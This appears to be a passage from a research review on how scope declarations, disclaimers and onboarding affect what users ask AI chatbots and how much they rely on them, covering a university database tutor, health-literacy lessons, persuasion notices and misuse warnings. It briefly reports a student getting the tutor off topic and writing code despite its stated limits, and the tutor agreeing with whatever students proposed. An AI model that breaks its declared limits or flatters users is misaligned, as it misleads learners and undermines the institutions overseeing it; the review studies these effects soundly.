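The researchers coded each first message as copied (all or part of the quiz question, pasted unchanged), paraphrased (the question reworded or with the student's own thoughts added), conceptual (a broader question about the course topic) or other (off-topic, or an attempt to get round the tutor's rules). The mix of categories differed between the three groups (chi-square = 17.1). Chance alone would produce a value that large about once in a hundred trials. The association between group and message type was modest, at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

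Students who had read the full prompt paraphrased more and copied less. Both they and the students who had read the summary asked fewer conceptual questions and sent slightly more off-topic messages, categorized as "other". If the groups were equal in size, each had about 63 students who chatted. Two or three students could then move a category's share by three to five percentage points, so the rise in off-topic messages could easily be due to chance.

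### Different wording, same answer wanted

The coding scheme does not match the limits that the students read about. The table compares the four codes with the restrictions, using one kind of message that Bo and colleagues report ("is option c correct?") and three invented ones.

| First message | Likely code | Do the restrictions allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The quiz question, pasted in | Copied | Not if the student wants the answer |
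| "Is option c correct?" | Paraphrased | No |
| "Why do databases need locks?" | Conceptual | Yes |
| "Who will win the hockey tonight?" | Other | No |

The drop in copying is weak evidence that the disclosure moved students towards requests the tutor was meant to handle. A student who asks about option c instead of pasting the question has changed how they ask, but probably still wants the same thing. Every student had also just attempted a quiz question and was about to revise the answer, so they were unlikely to have a different goal.

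It is also unclear whether the restrictions caused the drop in copying. Both disclosures ruled out direct solutions, but the full prompt deterred copying more than the summary did, so something else in the full prompt probably mattered. It described the assignment, so students may have assumed that the tutor already had the question. It also showed them how to write to a language model, and people readily imitate the style they are shown, as Zoltan-Ford's participants did with her stock-keeping program. One student who had read the full prompt began, "I will give you a locking protocol and an assumption about it", which sounds like a system prompt. Bo and colleagues did not test either explanation.

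The fall in conceptual questions is more worrying for a designer, because a tutor should encourage those questions. Bo and colleagues think students may have taken the description of the unit as a boundary and held back broader questions. Habitability predicts this loss when people can't tell where a scope ends.

Users are divided over whether they would rather see the full system prompt or a summary. In the survey for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, 27.0% of participants favoured seeing the full prompt and 22.8% a summary, while 59.8% wanted some disclosure at first use. A student in Bo and colleagues' study called the full prompt "almost too much".

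### The student who broke the rules

After the assignment, a student who had seen the tutor's full prompt reported, "I was able to take it completely off topic, this should not happen". The student had also got the tutor to write code. Bo and colleagues call this an unintended effect of stating the tutor's limits, and suggest the student may have been reacting to the tutor's instruction not to provide direct solutions.

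The student's comment would fit reactance, or the simpler idea that people get ideas of what to try from a list of prohibitions. But it is only one comment, and Bo and colleagues don't report how many students in each group attempted the same thing. Upper-year computer science students are also unusually likely to test software for fun, with or without a list of rules. "This should not happen" reads like a bug report, and the student may have thought that finding the fault was helpful.

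The incident shows that the tutor sometimes broke its stated limits. A student who discovers this knows the declaration is unreliable and may then ask for other things it excludes.

### Raised hopes

Students rated from 1 to 7 how helpful they expected an instructor-approved chatbot to be. They did this before and after reading their page, and again after using the tutor.

| Average change in perceived helpfulness | Full prompt or summary | Filler text |
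|---|---|---|
| After reading the page | +0.36 | +0.03 |
| After using the tutor | −1.28 | −0.83 |
| Both changes together | −0.92 | −0.80 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that the disclosures may have raised expectations too high. Contrast theory predicts the larger fall, since the tutor performed badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 of a mark out of 1 when they revised their answers with its help. But most of the extra fall only cancelled the extra rise, and the two groups ended up 0.12 points apart, a tiny gap given that individual students' changes varied by well over a point. The disclosures did little lasting damage to the tutor's reputation, though students disappointed in the middle of an assignment could still go elsewhere.

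The disclosures also mixed promises with limits, so the trial can't show which of them raised students' hopes. The promise of "good learning strategies" is a more likely cause than the limit "no code snippets". A greeting that listed only the restrictions might not have raised them.

Thirty-three students compared the tutor with ChatGPT, which neither disclosure mentioned, and most preferred ChatGPT. One said that the tutor "seemed like gpt 1 in comparison", although it ran on GPT-4. Bo and colleagues suggest describing a new tool's scope in relation to ChatGPT, because students already know it. Students also asked for sample prompts and tutorials on phrasing, which neither disclosure offered.

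With the full prompt, students' confidence in their revised answers rose less than the control group's, which was appropriate given the tutor's mistakes. But they changed about as many answers as everyone else.

### Warnings inside the replies

Bo and colleagues also tested a disclaimer, independently of the three pages. They instructed the tutor to end every reply to half of the students with a warning about its limitations and a reminder to check its accuracy. Students saw the disclaimer only after sending a message, so it did not declare the tutor's scope in advance and could not have affected their first request.

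| Measure | Disclaimer | No disclaimer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, out of 1 | −0.05 | −0.14 | .06 |
| Answer options changed | 1.04 | 1.26 | .19 |
| Words per student message | 26.0 | 22.0 | .03 |

These results only weakly support Bo and colleagues' recommendation of disclaimers as an easy way to reduce overreliance. The difference in scores, measured on one question, is about a quarter of a standard deviation and misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the disclaimer made students follow the tutor less, they should have changed fewer answers, but that difference is even less certain. Only message length differs clearly, and with several outcomes tested, one p-value could fall below .05 by chance.

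Another problem is that the tutor tended to mislead students on this question, partly because "None of these" was an option and the model was inclined to agree with whatever a student proposed. A student who ignored the tutor would have done better than average, so the result can't show whether the disclaimer made students check carefully or distrust everything. Trials designed to test disclaimers are a better guide.

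### Which health questions to ask

In the health trial by Ayre and colleagues, 191 people saw the animation, 203 saw the images and 198 were in the control group, which saw a government infographic about healthy eating. (The paper's abstract gives the control group as 205, but only 198 makes the total of 592 correct.)

Both lessons lowered people's intention to ask the higher-risk questions, the animation by about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from each other) and the images by about 0.4. These are respectable effects for a few minutes of teaching. But the control group averaged 3.12, close to the middle of the 1-to-5 scale, so most people were not eager to ask these questions in the first place.

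The results were consistent across the seven scenarios.

| Scenario | Animation | Images | Control | Animation minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Higher risk* | | | | |
| Advice about a specific treatment | 2.24 | 2.50 | 2.98 | −0.74 |
| Whether to see a doctor about symptoms | 2.39 | 2.76 | 3.13 | −0.74 |
| What a blood test result means | 2.62 | 2.80 | 3.26 | −0.64 |
| *Lower risk* | | | | |
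| Learning about a condition | 4.23 | 4.11 | 4.06 | +0.17 |
| Learning about treatments for it | 3.94 | 4.03 | 4.08 | −0.14 |
| What a blood test measures | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.84 | +0.12 |
| Simplifying reputable information | 3.63 | 3.53 | 3.60 | +0.03 |

Willingness to ask each of the three riskier questions fell by a similar amount, so no single scenario accounts for the result. The two blood test scenarios give the most informative comparison because they share a subject. People who saw the animation were slightly more willing than the control group to ask what a test measures, but much less willing to ask what a result means.

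The animation may have worked better than the images partly because people had to stay on its page for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, compared with one minute for the images. It also seems to have had the most effect on people who trusted ChatGPT. In the other two groups, people who started with high trust were more willing to ask the riskier questions than those who started with low trust, but Ayre and colleagues report no such gap among people who saw the animation.

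### A test of knowledge or of behaviour

The trial's public registration, *Evaluating educational interventions to support safe use of ChatGPT for health* (ANZCTR, 2024), lists the main outcome as "appropriate use of ChatGPT for health questions", but the researchers used a measure closer to a comprehension test.

The lesson is still available online, with a short quiz, in Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*. The reader imagines that a relative has gout and decides whether to ask ChatGPT each of seven questions. The correct answer is "try" for four and "avoid" for three. The trial also measured its outcome with seven scenarios, four lower-risk and three higher-risk, in the same order, and its published examples are also about gout. Ayre and colleagues say that the scores reflect people's ability to apply what they have learned to new situations.

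People who had seen the animation also knew more about ChatGPT, scoring 4.13 out of 5 on factual questions, compared with 3.14 for the control group. So the animation did teach them about ChatGPT, whether or not they would act on what they learned.

### Fewer requests or a better mix

Unsuitable requests can fall partly because people make fewer requests of every kind, as in the invented comparison of the two greetings. A provider would prefer a selective effect, in which unsuitable requests fall and suitable ones hold steady or rise.

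In Ayre and colleagues' results, the images and the animation lowered only the higher-risk questions' average, at least for intentions. The lower-risk average exceeded the higher-risk one by 0.77 points in the control group, 1.21 with the images and 1.52 with the animation. The lower-risk average was about 3.9 in every group, well below the maximum of 5 and far above the minimum, so it had room to move either way.

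Bo and colleagues found that a desirable kind of question became less common and off-topic messages did not decrease, so the effect was not selective.

| | Bo and colleagues | Ayre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 199 database students | 592 adults without a university education |
| Source of the message | The tutor's own introduction | Health researchers |
| Compulsory viewing time | 20 seconds | 60 seconds, or 3 minutes 40 seconds |
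| Outcome | First message typed | Stated intention to ask |
| Suitable requests | Fewer conceptual questions | No change |
| Unsuitable requests | Less copying with the full prompt; slightly more off-topic messages | Less intention to ask riskier questions |

The difference in outcomes could explain much of this contrast. Survey respondents lose nothing by saying they would avoid a question, whereas a student with a quiz open gives something up by not asking for the answer. The messages also differed. The health lessons gave examples of questions within and outside the limits and explained that the limits exist because ChatGPT lacks a person's full medical history. The tutor's summary listed restrictions without giving reasons.

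Who appears to set the limit may also affect what users ask. Health researchers can plausibly say that ChatGPT is bad at something, while students may read a tutor's refusal to give solutions as their instructor's rule. That could make the rule more authoritative or more tempting to break. Neither trial varied the source of the limit.

Both trials made people stay on the page, so their effects are probably larger than an ordinary greeting would have. Using the invented pass rates from the earlier discussion of warnings, 80% of students see a greeting and half of those read it, so it reaches 40%. If the animation reached only 40% of ChatGPT users, its average effect on the riskier questions would fall from 0.70 points to 0.28.

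For the statistics tutor, these findings support a greeting that gives one reason for the limit and one example each of what the tutor will and won't answer. "I can explain what a dosage study found, but I don't know your medical history, so ask a pharmacist what you can take" is longer than "I don't give medical advice", but it directs the student with the headache to a pharmacist and doesn't suggest that every question that mentions a drug is off limits. Nobody has compared such a greeting with a bare prohibition by measuring what users actually ask.

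### Advice written for an older model

Ayre and colleagues settled the content of their lessons between November 2023 and May 2024, and recruited participants in November and December 2024. Models have improved a lot since then. When they published, the researchers acknowledged that the skills people need would change, and that ChatGPT's new ability to draw on real sources had already removed some of its main limitations.

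The advice about test results has become outdated fastest. The lab's quiz advises against asking ChatGPT to interpret a blood test because it may not have enough context. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that can connect to people's medical records and help them analyse their results, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* says that it can help users "understand recent test results". Someone who follows the 2024 advice will avoid a use that OpenAI now advertises, and the reason for the advice is weaker for people who connect their records.

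The other two warnings have held up better. OpenAI says the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which roughly matches the lab's advice about symptoms and specific treatments. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which asking AI about symptoms did not help people make better decisions than other methods, such as an internet search. That result supports seeing a doctor about worrying symptoms, but it is a poor reason to choose a search engine over a chatbot. The trial must also have tested models older than its publication date.

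Advice that is out of date in one country can still be sound in another. According to InSight+ (2026), ChatGPT Health was not yet available in Australia in March 2026, so the lab's original audience could not use it.

Outdated advice also distorts research. Someone who repeated the trial today and counted every drop in questions about test results as a success might be counting the loss of useful requests. Researchers have to classify requests as suitable or unsuitable based on what the current assistant can do.

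Explaining the reason for a limit tends to stay useful longer than only telling users what to avoid. A user told to "avoid asking about test results" can't tell when that advice is out of date, but one told that the assistant "doesn't have your full history" can. Limits based on purpose also last longer than limits based on ability. A statistics tutor can keep declining medical questions however good its model becomes, but a warning that it makes arithmetic mistakes may already be wrong.

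A provider can update its greeting the day it releases a new model, whereas health researchers can't recall an animation that people watched last year. But a provider also benefits from describing more uses as suitable. In *ChatGPT wants to be your doctor now*, Ayre and Dunn call for independent public information about what these tools can do, updated as the tools change.

### Related trials from 2025 and 2026

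No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned a scope declaration and made the type of request its main outcome. The nearest randomised experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), is about persuasion. In it, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. One group saw no notice, a second saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw the label plus a statement that the chatbot would try to change their opinion, with an extract from its actual instructions. All three groups used the same chatbot, and the researchers gave it no information about which notice a person had seen.

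The notice about the chatbot's instructions changed what people wrote. Of those who saw it, 15.5% used an explicit phrase of disagreement, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They also sent slightly more messages (3.4 against 3.0), but this difference is far too small to explain the doubling. The chatbot shifted their opinions by 6.3 points out of 100, half the 12.6 points in the group without a notice. The AI label alone made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

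This is stronger evidence that a notice can change behaviour than Greubel and colleagues' investment experiment, in which many people disregarded a warning about the bank's interest. Quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its aim, may have been more convincing than a general warning. But the chatbot chose the subject and spoke first, so people decided how to respond to it rather than what to ask for.

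The experiment is also one of the few to measure how much of a notice people take in. Participants had to stay on the notice's page for at least 10 seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout the chat. Only 79.1% correctly recalled afterwards that they had seen the disclosure about the chatbot's aims. Presumably, fewer people would remember a greeting they could skip.

### Teaching students how to ask

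Three classroom studies examined the types of requests students made, but none randomly assigned individual students, and all used much more than a greeting.

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups in a probability and statistics course at the University of Tehran. Both had the same chatbot on the same platform. One group could use it freely, while the other received training, weekly reminders and rules, such as asking for reasoning before answers and for hints one step at a time. The software did not enforce the rules, so the comparison resembles a test of declaring limits without enforcing them.

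Three raters read 67 transcripts from 32 students and judged how many of six rules each one followed. Students in the guided group followed an average of 3.21 rules, compared with 2.43 in the other group, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations (p = .025). Nearly all students in both groups asked for explanations of concepts, so guidance did not produce the drop in conceptual questions that Bo and colleagues saw.

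Amanlou and colleagues moved two students in each direction between the groups according to how they behaved in the chats, which is bound to exaggerate the difference in behaviour between the groups. The figures for individual rules, which look more dramatic, appear to come from these rearranged groups. For example, students put reasoning before answers in 100% of guided transcripts and 22% of the others. The percentages for the six rules add up to averages of 3.78 and 2.25, which are close to the averages for the rearranged groups (3.73 and 2.18) but not to those for the original ones.

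In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel, 2025), a Dutch class used a programming tutor for six weeks before the researchers explained the difference between asking for understanding and asking for a solution, and reviewed each student's messages with them. Among the 14 students with data from both periods, the share of messages asking for solutions then fell (p = .036). It had been rising before the talk, even though the tutor had instructions not to give direct solutions. Students had often pasted in code that the tutor supplied, so they may have learned from its answers that asking worked, much as callers learned from the film guide's answers that they could speak naturally. Because the whole class received the talk and the total number of messages also fell, the change could partly reflect new topics or fading novelty.

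Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot and could accept a suggested prompt or write their own. Some suggestions left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not. For good prompts, the figures were 74.4% and 79.2%.

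This looks like another selective effect, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = .228). The workshop may have made pupils more discerning or just more inclined to reject suggestions. After accepting a poor prompt, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%), which suggests they were at least paying attention to the answers.

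All of these researchers could observe only part of what students asked. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), an experiment with programming tutors, 20 of 132 students (15%) said they had also used another chatbot. The share was highest, at 7 of 30, for a tutor that had access to the problem but responded with guiding questions instead of direct help, though the difference from the other tutors was not significant. The experiment varied how the tutors behaved, not what they declared about their scope. In Bo and colleagues' class, most of the students who mentioned ChatGPT preferred it, so some of the questions missing from the tutor's logs may have gone to ChatGPT.

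## Trials of disclaimers and onboarding against overreliance

A student who brings the statistics tutor a suitable question can still copy down a wrong answer. The scoped greeting includes the line "I sometimes slip on arithmetic, so check the numbers" to prevent this, and many assistants always show a vaguer version below the text box. Most trials of such notices have found small effects or none. Longer lessons have had mixed results, and practice seems to help only when people find out which answers were wrong.

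### Measuring overreliance

Most trials borrow a design from research on human advice. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The simplest measure, agreement, is how often the final answer matches the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this includes people who would have given that answer anyway. The switch fraction counts only people who change their answer to the AI's, which is overreliance if the AI was wrong.

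For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a student guesses that a jar holds 600 jellybeans, the AI's estimate is 1,000, and she changes her guess to 700. She has moved her guess 100 of the 400 beans towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Whether she was right to move depends on how many jellybeans the jar held. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, photographed a jar that held 856. For that jar, the AI's answer would have been wrong but closer than either of her guesses, so she should have moved further.

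Because a warning can also make people ignore good advice, a trial needs both right and wrong answers from the AI.

In ordinary use, people rarely write down an answer before they consult a chatbot, so researchers have looked for signs of overreliance in how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people using a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that ended up in a person's work.

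While planning the trip, people with high scores typically pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. People with low scores pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. In the summary and trip tasks, some low scorers began by reading the instructions closely, which no high scorers did.

These are correlations from timed tasks in which participants were told to use the chatbot. Someone in a hurry may paste whole paragraphs that happen to be correct. But a university could easily log how often students copy entire answers from its AI tutor, without knowing which answers were wrong. If a new greeting reduced this copying, the university would have a reason to look more closely at students' work.

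### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a familiar ChatGPT warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, which the researchers had written to fit either of two diagnoses, and chose a diagnosis for each. The student then saw an explanation of why the other diagnosis was correct, attributed to ChatGPT, and could switch to that diagnosis. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

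Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. The average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice. With only two options, each weight is 0 or 1, so the average is the share of answers that changed. Kiyak and colleagues conclude that trust in ChatGPT was already near a "behavioural floor", so a warning could hardly lower it further.

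That is plausible, but the trial was too imprecise to show that the warning had no effect. The odds of changing a diagnosis were 1.09 times as high with the warning as without it (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Given a rate of 15.3% without the warning, those limits correspond to rates of roughly 8% and 32% with it. The title "Warnings fail" is therefore too strong, because the results are compatible with a warning that halved the number of changes and with one that doubled it.

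The trial also measured how readily students took advice rather than whether they relied on it too much. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so a student who switched diagnoses had not necessarily made a mistake. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = .059). The warning may have made some students think harder without changing their decision.

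Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had high-school seniors solve maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. A randomly chosen group first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Puppart and Aru found that the text did not reduce overreliance and led students to ignore more of the correct advice. A floor effect cannot explain the lack of improvement, because the students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions.

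### Whether a disclaimer can raise trust

A disclaimer could conceivably backfire by making an assistant look honest. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) claims that AI disclaimers create overconfidence. The study collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who read short paragraphs of advice about finance, health and AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Respondents rated how much they trusted the paragraph and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

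The claim of overconfidence rests mainly on written comments, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to its reported influence. More worryingly, people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for the three kinds of disclaimer, so it is unclear what this question measured. Todkar did not check whether respondents had read the disclaimers, and nobody had to make a decision based on the advice.

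The idea still needs a better test. A student who reads "I sometimes slip on arithmetic" might assume that the AI tutor will detect its own mistakes and point them out. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many wrong answers students accept with and without the notice.

### Lower trust without better judgement

A more detailed warning can lower trust without helping people decide when to use an assistant. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group's only warning was the short disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" below sample conversations about health. The other groups first worked through a set of cards, each describing a risk of AI and giving an example of a bad reply.

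People who saw the cards trusted AI less for health information (2.73 out of 5, versus 3.13). They were no more confident about deciding when to use it (3.85, versus 3.97). Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks, but explaining the causes of the risks made no clear difference.

The cards also shifted people's preferences from a chatbot towards a search engine for medical questions and for help in living with a condition such as arthritis. For companionship, people preferred the chatbot whether or not they had seen the cards. This resembles the selective effect of Ayre and colleagues' animation, and suggests that a warning may influence where people take factual questions more than where they seek companionship. But Zhou and colleagues measured only the preferences people stated, just after some of them had read a list of AI's failings.

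### Warnings about motives

One kind of brief warning has had a substantial effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a chatbot that was instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read that language models can make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

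Without the warning, opinions moved an average of about 8 points out of 100 in the direction the chatbot argued. The warning reduced this shift by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also halved a chatbot's persuasive effect by disclosing its aim. Perhaps people find a warning about bias easier to act on than a warning about errors. Someone who learns that an argument is one-sided can discount it without knowing more about housing policy, but someone who learns that an answer might be mistaken still has to find the mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, since many of the investors in Greubel and colleagues' study disregarded the bank's financial interest in their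 choice.

These results also don't show that the warning made people more accurate, because the political questions had no agreed right answer. The chatbot was trying to persuade people in every conversation, so Orchinik and Rand could not test whether the warning would also make people resist sound, impartial advice. The statistics tutor isn't trying to persuade users, so warning them that it might be would be misleading.

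### Doubting an answer and checking it

The tutor is an example of what Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, call an organisation-backed advisor, a chatbot that people reasonably take to be giving information on behalf of a company, hospital, university or other organisation. People usually use these chatbots to get something done, such as changing a booking, not to assess their accuracy.

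In their review of research on AI errors, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A student may doubt an AI tutor's p-value but not recalculate it, recalculate it but repeat the tutor's mistake, or reject a correct p-value without checking it. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. When a notice fails to reduce overreliance, researchers therefore seldom know whether people never doubted the answer or doubted it but couldn't find the error.

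Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They are more hopeful about telling people where an AI tends to fail. In one study they describe, this helped people catch more errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. In another, a lesson that discredited AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

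There is still little evidence on whether people check some types of content more carefully than others. Studies of AI medical advice, for example, usually include no lower-risk topic for comparison, so they can't show that people check an answer more carefully because it is medical. An organisation can undermine its warning by advertising the same chatbot as reliable.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

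### General notices and warnings tied to an answer

A general notice applies equally to every answer, so users have to work out which ones to check. Suppose the tutor gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. A student who follows the notice has to check all 100 to find the 10 mistakes. If the tutor instead flagged 20 doubtful answers that included eight of the mistakes, the student could find those eight with 20 checks. If it flagged 20 answers at random, the student would find only two mistakes on average.

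Bo, Wan and Anderson tested both approaches on 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law-school admissions test and estimated the contents of jars. Participants answered alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, some of it bad. One group saw a standing disclaimer. A second saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A third received advice that implied an answer but left them to work out the last step.

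These measures reduced overreliance, but people generally made less use of good advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people rely on the right answers and reject the wrong ones, and only on the logic questions. The highlighting had the least effect on reliance, even though it was the most closely tied to each answer, and it worsened people's impressions of the advice. Leaving the last step to the user helped people stick to their own correct judgement but took them considerably longer.

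The highlighting's poor result may have more to do with the signal used to choose what to highlight than with the idea of flagging particular answers. A model can assign a low probability to a word in a true sentence because a synonym would fit equally well, and it can assign a high probability to every word in a false sentence. A warning about a particular answer is useful only if it appears on wrong answers more often than on right ones. The disclaimer's modest success is consistent with its weak result in the database class, and it suggests that even general notices don't always fail.

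The wording may also matter. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that survey respondents disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes", which told most of them nothing new, and preferred direct instructions such as "double-check for accuracy". The survey measured preferences, not behaviour, but its results favour the tutor's line about arithmetic, which names a weakness and says what to do about it. The university could repeat the line beside each calculation and leave it off explanations of concepts. That would require no estimate of the model's confidence and would give students fewer chances to get used to the warning.

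### Accuracy figures, explanations and controls

Besides warning people, onboarding can show them how accurate an assistant is, explain with examples how it works, or give them a slider to adjust its sensitivity. In 2019, Kocielnik and colleagues tested these three ways of setting expectations for an email assistant that detected meeting requests. According to *Inform, Explain, or Control* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023), these methods made people more willing to accept the assistant when it performed worse than they expected. That acceptance is useful to a company that wants to keep its customers, but people who accept an imperfect assistant might check its work more or less than before.

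Do and colleagues adapted the techniques for groups. They recruited 163 people online and put them in teams of three to six, with 25 minutes to write a tweet advertising a bake sale. A chatbot privately messaged people about whether they were contributing less than their teammates, and encouraged the quieter ones to say more. Depending on the team, the messages also included the chatbot's accuracy ("it is correct 77 out of 100 times"), an explanation of how it counted contributions, or a setting for its sensitivity. The setting did nothing, though most people believed it had worked.

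The explanation worked best, raising people's ratings of how well they understood the chatbot by 29% and making its messages less embarrassing. But members of teams given the accuracy figure contributed 28% less to the discussion than members of the other teams. They may have taken the 23% error rate as permission to ignore messages they didn't like. People who could adjust the chatbot rated their experience of the group 15% lower.

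None of the techniques much changed how accurate people expected the chatbot to be or how willing they were to use it. Do and colleagues suggest that teammates' influence diluted the effects, for instance when people saw somebody else disregard the chatbot. Each version had only ten teams, so a few unusual teams could have affected the results considerably. Still, students often work together, and one who reads a careful introduction to the tutor may learn more about how to treat it from a friend who copies its answers than from the introduction.

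### Practice with feedback

People might also learn an assistant's limits by using it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with undergraduates, who answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the main comparisons, the assistant argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. Some students were told the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

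In the first experiment, the instructions warned every student that the advisor "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. In the second, which repeated the procedure without feedback, assistants that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of students to switch to their answer on the fifth question, compared with 90% for assistants that had been right four times. The students had been unsure of their own answers to that question, so many might have switched anyway, but the warning hadn't taught them to tell a bad assistant from a good one.

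The third experiment was a harder test. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

| Share of students persuaded to give the wrong answer | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to resist the bad assistant when they received feedback, but without it they did not distinguish between the two assistants, as the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues also found that students relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, rather than building up trust gradually, and that only evidence of mistakes reduced this reliance. The machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which explained how models work but gave no such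 evidence, did not change overall reliance.

However, the students whom the assistant misled most often were those who had just had four pieces of good advice confirmed. A tutorial that shows only an assistant's successes could therefore increase overreliance. Random practice questions wouldn't reliably prevent this. If the tutor gets 5% of questions wrong, ten random questions have only about a 40% chance of including a mistake. The designer would have to deliberately include typical mistakes and tell students how common they are. Students who aren't told might become too suspicious and ignore good advice, as Puppart and Aru's did.

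Unlike real assistants, these were also either always right or always wrong, and the researchers told them to argue as persuasively as possible for the assigned answer. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to resist, but users get less help in spotting them because feedback often comes late or not at all. A student who takes the tutor's advice on an assignment may wait weeks for a mark, which might not show which step was wrong. The university could shorten that delay by offering practice problems with worked solutions, so that students can check the tutor's answers while they still remember why they believed them.

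## Trials of posted rules and warnings against deliberate misuse

Warnings about errors help people who want correct answers, but the classmate who hopes the statistics tutor will write his graded assignment probably knows that the university forbids this.

Some people misuse an assistant by mistake, making an out-of-scope or risky request because they have misjudged what it is for, what it can do or what its rules are. Others knowingly make requests that break the rules or could cause harm. A scope declaration can prevent mistaken misuse by supplying the missing information. Someone who intends harm already has that information, so a notice has to change something else, such as how likely they think the police are to catch them, how they feel about the victim, or whether they know where to get help. The database student had read the tutor's rules in full and still got it to write code. A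 list of prohibitions can also provoke reactance.

Intent can be weak, though. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which most self-reported offenders said they first came across child sexual abuse material by accident. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a considerable share of people who view it are willing to change. A warning might sway some of these people even if it has no effect on the most determined.

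### Warnings inside AI products

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned a usage notice or deterrent message inside a generative AI product and measured deliberate misuse, although AI companies use such messages. *More than 70 million warnings sent to people* (Carroll, 2026) lists ChatGPT among the services that warn people who look for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers who build on its models to consider warnings too.

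Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* reports figures from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child protection charity that works with OpenAI, Stability AI and many other companies. These companies' services showed 70 million warnings over two years, and 682,730 people, about one for every hundred warnings, clicked through to the charity's support service, Stop It Now. The total includes warnings from search engines, social media and pornography sites as well as AI companies, and there was no comparison group, so the figures can't show how many people the warnings stopped.

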